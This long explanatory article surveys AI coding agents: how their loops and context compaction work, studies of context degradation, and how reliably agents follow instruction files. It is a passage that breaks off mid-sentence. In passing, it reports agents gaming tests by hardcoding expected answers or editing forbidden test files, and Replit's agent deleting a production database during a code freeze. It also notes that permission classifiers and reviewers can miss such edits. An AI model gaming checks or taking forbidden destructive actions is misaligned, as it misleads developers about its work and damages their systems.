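# AI coding agents in long use: drift, test shortcuts and the cost to developers of checking the work

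## How a coding agent works and what its user must check

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it judges a task finished. Anthropic sells one called Claude Code, and OpenAI sells one called Codex. A developer types a request in ordinary language, and the agent may work for minutes or hours before it returns changed files and a short closing message. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers for *AI Coding Agents* (2026). It found that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly between May and July 2026, and 68% used them daily.

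The agent's closing message and its code may both be wrong, so someone has to check them. How hard that is depends largely on the design of the loop.

### The loop, step by step

The model only takes in and produces text. The harness does everything else. It is the program around the model that supplies its tools, runs its commands and manages what it reads.

Suppose a small firm sells an invoicing application, and its customers want to download their invoices as a comma-separated file that a spreadsheet can open. The firm's developer has written 40 acceptance tests for this export. An acceptance test is an automated check that decides whether delivered code does what someone asked for; one of the 40 creates three invoices, runs the export and compares the resulting file with a correct one. At the start all 40 fail, since there is no export yet. The project also has a standing rule that agents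 must not edit existing tests, and the 40 count as existing. The developer asks the agent to add the export and make the tests pass. Then roughly this happens:

1. The harness puts together a prompt. In Codex, as Bolin explained in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), it contains OpenAI's own instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, the user's standing instructions and, last, the request.
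2. The model reads the prompt as tokens and generates more of them. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, on average a little shorter than an English word. The new tokens form either a tool call, such as a command to list the project's files, or a message to the user.
3. If they form a tool call, the harness runs the command and adds the result to the end of the text.
4. The harness sends the whole text, now longer, back to the model. It has to, because the model keeps nothing between calls, as Willison explains in *How coding agents work*.
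5. The cycle repeats. The agent opens the invoice code, writes an export module and runs the tests. The harness adds the output, which shows 31 passes and 9 failures, and the model's next tool calls edit the module and run the tests again.
6. At some point the model generates a message with no tool call in it, perhaps that the export works and all 40 tests pass. The harness shows this to the developer, and the loop stops.

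*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives a short algorithm for the loop that ends at the sixth step. Its inner part repeats until T = ∅, where T is the set of tool calls in the model's latest response. This is the only stopping condition, so a response that says all 40 tests pass and contains no tool calls ends the loop, whether or not the agent ran the tests. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* similarly says that the loop stops when Claude judges that it has completed the task or needs more context.

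*Inside the Scaffold* (2026) compares the source code of 13 coding agents and finds that 11 combine several kinds of loop, for example by adding automatic retries or a cycle that runs tests and feeds the failures back to the model. A harness that reruns the tests itself will detect a false report of their results, but not that the tests were too weak.

A coding agent can take many actions between human messages. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 for *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to around ten actions on average, sometimes over 100. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, what counts as done) but only 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write). A model estimated those shares by reading transcripts,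 so they are rough, but the gap is large enough that some error would not change the overall pattern.

### What the agent has to work from

The harness sends everything again at each step, and every file the agent opens and every test run adds to that text. Each model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once, which is a million for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A single turn with hundreds of tool calls can fill the window, and the quality of the work tends to fall before it is full.

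Harnesses handle a long session history by compaction, which means replacing it with a summary so that the agent can continue. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes how the harnesses of Claude Code and Codex check after each tool result whether the text has passed a threshold, and compact it if so. An agent can hardly do long tasks without compaction. The one agent in the *Inside the Scaffold* comparison that has no compaction method crashes when its context window overflows.

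The complete history is usually still on the developer's disk, so a harness could in principle write a fresh summary from it at every call. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that with 800,000 tokens of history and a 100,000-token summary, one call to Fable 5 would cost $8 for reading and $5 for writing, before any discount for cached text, and the writing alone would take about 26 minutes. Harnesses therefore carry the summary forward, and the next compaction summarises a text that already contains the last summary. If the invoicing session reaches its threshold just after a long test run and the summary omits which nine tests failed, the agent can run them again. But nothing in the loop would restore an omitted remark that the developer typed an hour earlier, such as an instruction that the export must skip draft invoices.

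Anthropic warns of this loss in its Claude Code documentation and tells users to keep lasting project rules in an instruction file, which the agent loads when a session starts. Claude Code uses a file named CLAUDE.md and can instead read AGENTS.md, a file for other coding agents. The invoicing firm's rule about existing tests belongs in this file. But an instruction file only adds text to the prompt, so it makes the agent less likely to edit a test without preventing it. To block such edits, a developer has to use something outside the prompt, such as file permissions.

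### Where the developer can check, and what slips past

The user can first check the agent's work when it proposes a plan. Claude Code has a mode in which the agent explores the project and proposes a plan without editing the source files. Users seem to read these plans. Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users reject 39% of them, compared with 3% of requests for permission to take a single action. A plan for the export would name the new module, the download button and the test run. But it would look the same whether the agent then wrote a real exporter or took a test shortcut, such as writing code that returns the answers the 40 tests expect.

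The developer can then watch the running session and interrupt it, but few people watch closely for long. For the same report, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers and, partway through each one's session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automatic classifier, so a careful developer at work may well do better. Still, attention very likely fades over dozens of prompts.

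The classifier checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, so it would ordinarily miss an edit to a test file inside the project. Experienced users have also moved away from approving each step. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a summary of Anthropic's usage data, they let the agent run for longer and interrupt more often when something looks unusual.

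Once the loop has ended, the edits typically become a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that a reviewer examines before it joins the main code. A reviewer who opens the test files will quickly see whether the agent has edited them, but mistakes in plausible code are much harder to catch. Newport's *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* describes a senior engineer whose agent-written features crashed his employer's product twice. The engineer blamed hard-to-spot bugs and admitted that review is easy to skip when everyone is trying to go faster. A reader replied that they had spent several days reviewing an agent's bug fix and got it through a strict review by colleagues, but could barely explain it to a manager a week later. Two anecdotes prove little about how common these problems are, but they show that developers can skip the review, or do it carefully and still not understand the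 code.

Tests take far less effort than reading the code, and developers can hand them to the agent more easily than any other check. But a passing test shows only that the code handles the case in that test. Perhaps none of the 40 tests includes a customer whose name has a comma in it, which in a comma-separated file can push every later value into the wrong column. To measure how much unacceptable work passes tests, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers, the people who decide what enters an open-source project, to review 296 pull requests by AI agents. Nearly all had passed an automated grader built from tests. The maintainers also reviewed human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. After adjusting for that strictness, METR found that the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of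 the agents' test-passing work. Some of the rejected work was merely poor in style, some broke other code, and some did not fix the reported problem. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the agents had one attempt with no feedback, so the share rejected could be quite different for current agents.

A held-out test narrows the gap. It checks the same requirements, but the agent never sees it, so the model cannot fit its code to it. The invoicing developer could write ten more tests, including one for the comma case, and keep them out of the project until the agent has finished. Benchmarks use a similar idea. SWE-bench Verified, the one METR drew on, consists of 500 real bug fixes from twelve Python projects, and Epoch AI explains that the benchmark's makers kept only fixes whose pull requests also changed the project's tests. However, OpenAI points out that tests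 from pull requests often check for one specific change, so they can be too strict about how an agent solves the task.

The remaining way to find faults is through use of the software. If nobody else finds the comma problem, a customer will, perhaps when an accountant's totals don't match at the end of a quarter. Use reveals faults that nobody thought to test for, but only in the cases that happen to arise, and by then the developer may be unable to undo the damage. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, which makes edits to the code easy to undo, but the snapshots don't cover actions on remote systems such as databases.

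### From suggesting lines to completing tasks

Earlier AI programming tools only suggested the next line or few lines as the developer typed, and the developer accepted or ignored each suggestion on the spot. Developers switched to agents quickly. Truell reported in *The third era of AI software development* that Cursor, which sells a code editor, had about 2.5 times as many users of its suggestion feature as of its agents in March 2025. By February 2026, it had twice as many agent users as suggestion users.

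Estimates of agent use vary widely. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a survey of 1,100 people in April, found that 59% used agents at work, up from 31% in 2025 but far below the JetBrains figure from a few weeks later. The sample included students and executives, but the figure for full-stack developers was also 59%, so the mix of jobs does not explain the difference. Recruitment and the wording of the questions probably explain more of it. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports that developers in the same JetBrains survey estimated that, on average, agents had fully written about 47% of their code in the previous month, while 38% was written with some AI assistance and 27% by hand. These averages add up to more than 100% because respondents chose from ranges and because people's estimates of their own work are imprecise.

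Pooling findings about suggestions with findings about agents would be a mistake. Researchers studying suggestions can measure how often developers accept a line they can see on the screen, while those studying agents have to judge whether a finished change is good when the developer saw little of how it was made.

In the first half of 2025, METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers take 19% longer to finish their tasks. It began a second experiment that August, but by February METR (2026) had concluded that the new data were unreliable, largely because agents had changed what it was trying to measure. More developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Of those who did, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Some worked on other things while an agent ran and found it hard to tell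 how long a task had taken. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it does not trust its data enough to estimate by how much.

Survey trends have a similar break. Stack Overflow asked about "AI tools" from 2023 to 2025 but about "AI tools or AI agents" in 2026, so the 2026 results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* notes that the definition of a professional developer also changed.

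Results from the agent period can also go out of date, because developers update harnesses much faster than companies retrain models. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) describes how an update can change an agent's tools, its handling of context or the point at which its loop ends while the model stays the same. An error rate measured for Codex in spring may therefore no longer hold in autumn.

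## How an agent's work worsens as its context fills

An agent's context grows with every tool call, and much of the added text soon stops being useful. Suppose the invoicing session starts with a prompt of 20,000 tokens, and the agent then makes 60 tool calls that each add about 3,000 more. By the end, the context holds about 200,000 tokens, including the first draft of the export module, which the agent has since rewritten, and error messages from tests that now pass. This build-up is called context bloat. The loss of quality that can come with it is called context degradation, though developers more often call it "context rot".

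The firm's 2,000-token instruction file makes up 10% of the context at the start and 1% at the end. The whole file is still there, so its smaller share doesn't by itself prove that the model uses it less well. An experiment would have to test whether it does.

### What the session costs

Since the harness resends everything at each step, the model reads the early text dozens of times. After k tool results the context holds 20,000 + 3,000k tokens. The 60 calls to the model that produce tool calls therefore process

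Σ (k = 0 to 59) of (20,000 + 3,000k) = 1,200,000 + 5,310,000 = 6,510,000

input tokens, and the call that produces the closing message adds another 200,000. The total grows roughly with the square of the session's length. With 120 tool calls instead of 60, it would be 23.8 million.

Nearly all of this is repetition, and providers charge much less for text they have cached, meaning they have kept its processed form from an earlier call. *CTXAgent* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026) lists prices for Claude Opus 5.5 of $4 per million fresh input tokens, $5 per million written to the cache and $0.20 per million read from it. At those prices, the 6.5 million tokens would cost about $26 without caching and $2.25 with it, provided the cache never expires during the session. Caching lowers the bill, but the model still has to take all 200,000 tokens into account. It also works only while the beginning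 of the text stays the same, so if a harness deletes something from the middle, the provider charges again for processing everything after the cut.

### Chroma's experiments of 2025

The best-known study of context degradation began with records of coding agents working on SWE-bench. One of its researchers recalls in *Context Rot*, a short web page about the project, that she noticed the agents' choices getting worse as the runs went on. They repeated the same mistake several times or lost track of critical information from earlier. The records alone don't establish whether length was the cause, because the later part of a task is often harder too.

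Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) kept the difficulty of the task fixed and changed only the length of the input. It tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chroma makes retrieval software for AI applications, so it had a commercial interest in showing that long inputs work badly, but it published its code for others to check.

Most of the experiments used a "needle in a haystack" test, in which a researcher hides one sentence in a long text and asks a question that only this sentence answers. In the usual version, the sentence and the question share so many words that the match is easy to find. Chroma wrote eight sentences for each topic, some closer to the question's wording than others. After checking that its collections of essays and research papers did not already contain an answer, it placed the sentences in them and tested each combination at eight input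 lengths and 11 positions.

On short inputs, the stronger models found the sentence that answered the question even when the two shared little wording. Performance fell as the input grew, and fell faster when the sentence and question had less wording in common. Chroma also added distractors, sentences that resemble the answer but are wrong. If the question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, a distractor might give advice from a college professor. One distractor lowered performance, and four lowered it further. When they missed the answer, the Claude models tended to reply that they could not find the information, while the GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer. All 18 models did better when Chroma shuffled the surrounding sentences, and nobody has a good explanation for that.

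Two further tests are harder to interpret. Chroma asked each model 306 questions about old chat conversations, providing either the full history, about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant part, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version, but that version also removed the need to search for the relevant part. In the other test, models had to copy a list of up to 10,000 words that were identical except for one. They did worse as the list grew, but a longer list also requires a longer answer, so the test measures how well models produce long outputs as well as how well they read long inputs.

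The sentence-finding experiments are convincing evidence that longer input alone made mid-2025 models perform worse. None of the tasks involved code, though, and the researcher warns on their page that more training may remove the effect. *P6* (2025), notes on a talk by Chroma's Kelly Hong, adds that no model was best on every task, so a ranking from one long-context test may not hold on another.

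### Five possible causes

Researchers have proposed several reasons for the decline, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The most general explanation is that attention spreads over more text. To generate each token, a model gives every earlier token a weight, and in the standard design the weights add up to one. The firm's instruction file shares this weight with 18,000 other tokens at the start of the session and 198,000 at the end. However, a model can learn to put almost all the weight on a few relevant tokens, so the file does not necessarily lose influence in proportion. Chroma did not examine the models' internal workings and offers no mechanism. *CORVUS* (2026), which concerns duplicate files in agents' contexts, cites an experiment in which longer input lowered performance even with perfect retrieval. That result is consistent with diluted attention, but the dilution remains an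 inference.

Similar but irrelevant passages are a much better established cause, because Chroma added them deliberately and measured the harm. A codebase contains many such passages. For example, the invoicing application might have one function that formats amounts for printed invoices and another that formats them for the tax report, when the export needs only one of them.

Studies disagree on whether the position of information in the input affects how well models use it. *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026) cites research showing that models retrieve information worst from the middle of a long text. Chroma found no notable difference between the 11 positions it tested. In its copying test, though, accuracy was highest when the one word that differed came near the beginning, so position seems to matter for some tasks and not others. Moving an important rule to the top of the prompt is easy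 but not a dependable fix.

Contradictory old attempts probably matter more in coding than in any of Chroma's tests. After several rewrites, the invoicing agent's context may hold four versions of the export module, only one of which matches the file on disk. If the model's next edit follows an older version, the edit can fail or bring back a bug. *CORVUS* keeps duplicate and outdated copies of files out of the history to prevent this. The danger is plausible but mostly inferred, because experiments have rarely varied only the number of failed attempts.

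Compaction can also lose details. Researchers can measure this by asking for a detail afterwards, but their results conflict. Busch and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which side constraints survived compaction only about 17% of the time. In their own long sessions, Busch and colleagues planted facts and file contents, deleted the files, and later asked the agents to answer from memory. In the main set of sessions, Claude Code, Codex and the team's own harness passed every check, including more than 1,700 in which compaction occurred between the planting of the fact and the question.

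The difference may be due to the kind of information involved. A planted fact is short and plainly stated, whereas a constraint like "skip draft invoices" can look like a passing remark once the agent has dealt with it. Neither experiment tested whether a summary preserves the lessons of debugging. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, compaction can leave out why a fix failed or how a component behaves, details an agent needs to avoid trying the same fix again.

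### How much of the effect remains in 2026

The steepest recorded falls in coding performance come from older models. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that on LONGCODEU, a 2025 benchmark, nine models got substantially worse at understanding code beyond 32,000 tokens, although their advertised windows ranged from 128,000 to a million. *The Spec Growth Engine* cites a strong model whose score on a software benchmark fell from 29% to 3% as the context grew from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. It also describes the popular advice to be careful once the window is 40% full as a rule of thumb with no proven threshold behind it. The invoicing session would fill 20% of a million-token window but all of a 200,000-token one, so a percentage alone is not very informative.

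In February 2026, *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) still found a large decline on office tasks. It gave seven models tasks such as collecting exam dates from emails and course pages into a spreadsheet, and kept the instructions the same while increasing the data the agent had to search from 8,000 tokens to 256,000. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 96% to 15%, and GPT-5.2 from 72% to 21%. Opus's score fell partly because its window held only 200,000 tokens and the harness cut off the oldest text. GPT-5.2 did poorly even with room left in its window. At 128,000 tokens of data, it completed only 39% of the tasks, although its runs averaged 141,000 tokens in a window of 400,000.

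The longer runs contained errors that seldom appeared in the short ones. One agent fetched the first 100 products from a store with more than 200, found none that met the criteria and stopped. Another read a machine's vibration value correctly as 1.61 and later wrote it down as 2.46. But more data also meant more work, and an agent with more courses to enter has more chances to get one wrong, even if context length has no effect on it. LOCA-bench shows that agents became unreliable on larger jobs, but it is unclear how much of this was due to context length.

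Newer models retrieve information far better. OpenAI tests this with conversations that contain several nearly identical requests, where the model must reproduce the answer to a particular one. In its September 2026 results, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% at 512,000 to a million. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5% and 73.8%. But agents must do more than retrieve information, and scores on a harder test still fall as the input grows. On a test of tracing connections through a large network written out as text, Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million, according to Anthropic figures reported by the blog Agentpedia. However, as Chroma had pointed out, the network in this test grows with the input, so the task gets harder too.

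The most useful evidence for coding is an October 2026 experiment by Busch and colleagues. They gave seven current models sessions of 101 to 115 turns that mixed programming exercises with multi-step scientific problems. Each model ran the sessions twice, once with tools for condensing its own context and once with the whole history growing. If a long history harmed the code, the runs without those tools should have scored worse. The table shows the four models that cut their contexts most consistently, each over three sessions. The models differed only on the scientific steps.

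| Model | Largest context, managed / unmanaged | Scientific steps passed out of 80, managed / unmanaged | Cost per session, managed / unmanaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77,000 / 244,000 | 77 / 80 | $4.80 / $8.37 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90,000 / 289,000 | 71 / 72 | $5.03 / $7.30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90,000 / 293,000 | 71 / 76 | $31.61 / $60.39 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 151,000 / 337,000 | 70 / 69 | $19.46 / $19.14 |

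The long histories did no visible harm. Opus passed every solvable step both with a context of around 244,000 tokens and in separate short chats that never exceeded 38,000. On a harder set with real software repositories, where unmanaged contexts exceeded 400,000 tokens, Opus and Sol did slightly better with a managed context and Fable did slightly worse. All of these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

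A current top model can probably write correct code with 200,000 tokens in its context, at least when most of the old text is merely irrelevant. The sessions moved between separate problems and contained few abandoned attempts at the same one. The results are much less informative about a day spent on a single difficult bug, which fills the context with wrong theories and broken code.

Agents still get worse over a long project. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave nine current models chains of 5 to 15 requests on one codebase and allowed two to four hours for each request. The models passed 41% of the steps in the first fifth of a chain and 28% in the last fifth. Earlier failures seem to explain this drop better than context degradation does, because an agent passed 70% of the steps that followed a success and only 14% of those that followed a failure. Each step starts from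 the code the agent left, so an early design mistake can spoil everything built on it. In one case, an agent saw a program return "not a number" where the documentation required zero, but accepted the result because the code inherited from the previous release did the same.

Some chains are also harder than others, which would produce runs of failures without any inherited mistakes. The benchmark's makers have not yet tested this by starting each step from correct code. They found that, for the same step and model, passing and failing sessions lasted about equally long. If a full context were the main cause of failure, the failing sessions should usually have been longer, though time is only a rough substitute for tokens. A developer who starts a fresh session to clear the context may therefore see little improvement, because the faulty code will still be there.

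### When the provider is at fault

Users can also blame a long session for a problem on the provider's servers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three overlapping faults that lowered the quality of Claude's responses in August and early September.

One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a longer context window. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first, then rose to 16% in the worst hour on August 31 after a routine change to how Anthropic balanced traffic. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server, and their follow-up messages were then likely to go to the same server. A longer session gave this more chances to happen, so quality could seem to decline with length even if length itself had no effect. Starting a new session might then have helped only because its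 messages happened to go to the right kind of server.

The other two faults affected how Claude chose its next token. They sometimes produced Thai or Chinese characters in an English reply, or obvious syntax errors in code. Anthropic's routine evaluations missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

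A later fault resembled context degradation even more closely. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that on March 26, 2026, the company began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The harness should have done this once, when the user returned, but a bug made it do so on every later turn. The agent could still see its edits but not why it had made them, and users complained that it was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. In the same weeks, it had lowered the default amount of reasoning, which made Claude Code seem less intelligent to users and added to the confusion.

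The same symptoms had prompted Chroma's study, but in this case excessive deletion caused them. Users' impressions of long sessions from those periods are therefore weak evidence of context degradation. Server faults cannot explain the results of the controlled experiments, because Chroma saw the same pattern in models from several companies and published before the first of these faults appeared. A developer who suspects that a full context is causing poor work can give the same model the same task in a fresh session on the same day, several times if possible, since one better result could be due to luck or a different server.

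### What each remedy throws away

Every way of shrinking an agent's context removes something the agent may need later. For current models, the savings are clearer than any gain in quality.

A fresh session discards everything that is not in the project's files or the new request. Splitting the invoicing work into three sessions of 20 tool calls each would reduce the total input from 6.5 million tokens to 2.9 million, though the reduction would be smaller if each new session had to reread the same files. Chroma's comparison of 300-token and 113,000-token prompts suggests that quality can improve too, but its researchers already knew which text was relevant, while a developer starting over has to guess. A new session is easiest to justify when the next task is unrelated, such as fixing a login bug after finishing the export.

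**Written notes** preserve only what the agent chose to record. LOCA-bench tested them by letting agents save information in files while working through 128,000 tokens of data. Gemini 3 Flash's success rate rose from 21% to 31% and GPT-5.2's from 39% to 44%, while DeepSeek V3.2's fell from 11% to 8%. There were only 75 runs per setting, so GPT-5.2's gain amounts to four more successes. OpenAI now lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes in Codex when a context window fills, and the agent can search earlier windows for anything the notes omitted. That should reduce the risk from a bad summary, though OpenAI has not published a measurement of the gain.

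Trimming tool output is a good first choice for coding, because the agent can usually reopen a file or rerun a test. If the invoicing agent's results averaged 1,000 tokens instead of 3,000, the session would end at 80,000 tokens and process about 3 million in total. *Turning Interaction History into Execution State* (2026) collects several measurements. In one, agents solved as many tasks when old tool output was replaced with placeholders as when a model summarised it, and the placeholders cost roughly half as much as leaving everything in. In another, AgentDiet cut input by about 40% to 60% by removing redundant and outdated material, with comparable results.

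Keeping bulky output out of the context works better still. In LOCA-bench, some agents could write a short program that called the tools, processed the results and returned only the answer. This raised the success rate of GPT-5.2 from 39% to 49% and of DeepSeek from 11% to 24%, the largest gain for either model. Deleting old tool output later gave GPT-5.2 only one extra success. The shorter context may not explain the whole gain, because a program written to check every page of a product list is also less likely to stop after the first.

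Compaction, which condenses an agent's history, discards the original wording, including details whose importance nobody has yet recognised. It barely changed accuracy in LOCA-bench, where GPT-5.2 fell from 39% to 36% and Gemini 3 Flash rose from 21% to 24%. In the sessions run by Busch and colleagues, letting the model decide when to condense its history cut Opus's costs by 43% with no significant loss of quality. It saved nothing with Fable, because Anthropic charges so little for that model's cached text. Sol wrote such long summaries that one very long session cost $26.29, compared with $12.14 for the same model in Codex.

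Some evidence suggests that compaction can help even when space is not short. In *AutoCompact*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to decide when to compact, and it improved even with a 256,000-token window that never overflowed. But they trained its coding at the same time, so better timing may not explain the whole improvement. In everyday use, the safest time to compact is at the end of a subtask. If the invoicing agent compacts after the exporter passes its tests, it mostly loses details it no longer needs, whereas in the middle of debugging it may lose the reason its last fix failed.

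**Separate agents for searching** keep the search out of the main agent's context. The main agent sends a second one to find, for example, every place where the application formats a date, and receives a short answer. It never sees the files the second agent read, so it cannot easily notice if a relevant one was missed. *P6* recommends this arrangement for long coding tasks but reports no test of it. In the one relevant result from LOCA-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 34% on its own and 27% in a harness that let it use such agents, apparently because it often launched them without the tools they needed and then had to redo the work itself. That was an older model doing office tasks in an unfamiliar environment, so the result is weak evidence about a current agent searching a codebase.

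A team can find out which of these it needs by measuring its own agents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* defines effective context length as the largest context at which a model still meets a chosen standard of reliability on a given kind of work. The invoicing firm could give an agent the same ten small changes with 20,000, 100,000 and 200,000 tokens of real session history already in its context, and count how many it gets right at each length. If the counts are about the same, trimming the context will mainly save money.

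## How agents stop following standing instructions

The invoicing firm's instruction file forbids agents to edit existing tests. Suppose the developer reviews a finished session and finds that the agent edited three of them anyway. The developer can't tell from the edits alone what went wrong. The agent may have ignored the rule from the start, or followed it for an hour and then stopped. Or it may have had the rule in its context throughout but given priority to another request, such as making all 40 tests pass. A fourth kind of failure affects the agent's manner rather than its actions, as when an agent told to reply in one plain line starts to chat.

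The cause is often just as hard to establish when the damage is serious. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a user's production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the live system. An agent can break a freeze because the instruction has dropped out of its context, or because it treats its current task as more important. Repeating the instruction might prevent the first problem but would help much less with the second.

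Developers tend to call all of these failures "drift". Strictly, instruction drift means that an agent follows its instructions less reliably as a session goes on, and only some of the evidence shows this.

### What instruction files contain and what they cost

*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of 22,854 repositories, found that most instruction files cover much more than coding style. Among the projects that had instructions for agents, 85.4% included rules about workflow and 79.3% included rules about the agent's behaviour. The invoicing firm's rule against weakening tests to make them pass is less common, appearing in only 4.9% of the files that had rules on writing tests.

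Instruction files change what agents do. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran four models on 300 tasks from well-known Python projects and 138 from lesser-known ones whose developers had written instruction files. Agents used the package manager uv an average of 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it, and less than once per hundred tasks when it didn't.

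But the agents did not solve significantly more tasks. Files written by developers raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points, and files written by a model lowered it by 0.5 points on one set of tasks and 2 on the other, all differences small enough to be chance. The model-written files raised costs by 20% and 23%, and the developers' files by up to 19%. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, a task from the lesser-known projects cost $1.15 without a file and $1.30 with the developers' file. Costs rose partly because the agents followed the instructions, running more tests and reading more files. Many of the files included overviews of the codebase, but these did not help the agents find the relevant code sooner.

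Studies disagree about whether rules files make agents more expensive to run. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), which compares how four agents handle a rules file, lists one experiment in which such files reduced running time and output, and another in which they made no measurable difference to correctness. The result probably depends on what is in the file. A line giving the test command can save time because the agent doesn't have to guess it, but a page describing folders that the agent would open anyway only adds to what it has to read. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only what the project's other documentation lacks.

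### Rules that agents never apply

An agent can't follow a rule it hasn't read. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* cites a study by Yang, He and Zhou of projects that keep their policy on AI contributions in a separate file. Without a reminder, agents opened that file in only 12 of 347 runs. The count excludes AGENTS.md, which the harness loads automatically, so moving an important rule there solves this particular problem.

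An agent may not follow a rule that has been loaded. In *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), an agent had a working tool for storing and retrieving notes, four relevant notes already stored, and repeated advice in its instruction files to use them. It never used the tool in 114 turns, so the failure was present from the start rather than developing over time.

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of compliance in real projects, suggests that many rules are like this. The researchers compared instruction files with 6,541 commits that Copilot, Claude Code and Codex had made in 268 repositories. They used a language model to extract 14,902 candidate instructions from the files. Of these, 6,552 were explicit, described a concrete action and looked checkable from the resulting files.

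For each instruction, another model wrote ten small scripts to check whether a commit followed it, along with artificial examples of commits that did and didn't. The researchers accepted a script if it classified at least two of the examples correctly and gave largely the same results as another script. They ended up with scripts for 4,123 instructions, but only 2,053 of those instructions applied to any commit in the data. An instruction about Python names, for instance, doesn't apply to a commit that changes only a settings file.

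Agents followed 54.4% of the instructions in every commit where the instruction applied, 37.3% in none and 8.3% in only some. The average compliance rate per instruction was 59.8%, which is misleading because agents rarely followed an instruction only some of the time.

The median instruction had only three relevant commits, and about a quarter of instructions had just one, so their rate could only be 0% or 100%. But small samples don't explain the whole split, because 86.2% of instructions with at least five relevant commits were still at one extreme or the other.

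Faulty scripts are a more serious problem. When one of the researchers inspected 94 accepted scripts, only 71.3% did what the instruction required. A common fault was to treat an example as the rule, so that a script accepted only the exact file name used in the instruction's example and wrongly reported violations. Other scripts reported compliance whenever they found nothing to check, and the researchers' filter for irrelevant commits may have missed some of those cases. The two faults push the average in opposite directions, but a faulty script is likely to make the same mistake about every commit, which would make a rule seem always or never followed. The split is probably real, but the 37.3% figure could be well off.

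Copilot followed 66.0% of instructions on average and Claude Code 52.2%, and the gap remained when the researchers excluded instructions with few commits. However, the agents worked in different projects under different rules, so this is not a fair comparison. Agents also followed instructions about writing code more often than instructions about testing (63.6% versus 49.2%).

Voria and colleagues calculated one rate per instruction across separate commits. They did not measure whether compliance fell within a session, so "drift" would be the wrong word for their results. A team that finds a rule in the "never" group should suspect the rule's wording, or how the agent receives it, before blaming long sessions.

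### Whether compliance falls within a session

The most detailed evidence comes from McMillan's *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), a study of 1,650 Claude Code sessions. The instruction file told the agent to begin every function (a named block of code that does one job) it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`, supposedly for an internal audit. A program checked each of 16,050 functions for the comment. Without the instruction, none of 1,669 functions had it, so its presence could only be a response to the instruction.

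McMillan mainly wanted to know whether the design of the file matters, so he varied four of its features. Most sessions used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a website template, with five tasks ranging from adding a button to building an analytics page.

| Feature | Versions tested | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250, 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule | top, quarter, middle, three quarters, bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
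| Number of files | one, two, four | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradictory rule in a second file | absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of the four had a detectable effect. For length and contradiction, a further statistical test favoured "no effect" over an effect by about 10 to 1 and 19 to 1, respectively. For position and the number of files, McMillan could rule out only differences above roughly six percentage points. These results don't support the popular advice to keep these files short for the sake of compliance, at least up to 500 lines.

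The task mattered much more. The agent included the comment in 71.3% of functions when it built the analytics page and in 45.1% when it reorganised an existing sidebar. Unlike the analytics task, the sidebar task mostly involved changing old code, which had no such comments. This may explain the gap, but the two tasks differed in too many other ways to tell.

McMillan also noticed that compliance fell as a session went on. On average, each further function the agent wrote had 5.6% lower odds of containing the comment. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 90% compliance means odds of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. A 5.6% reduction multiplies the odds by 0.944. After ten more functions they would be

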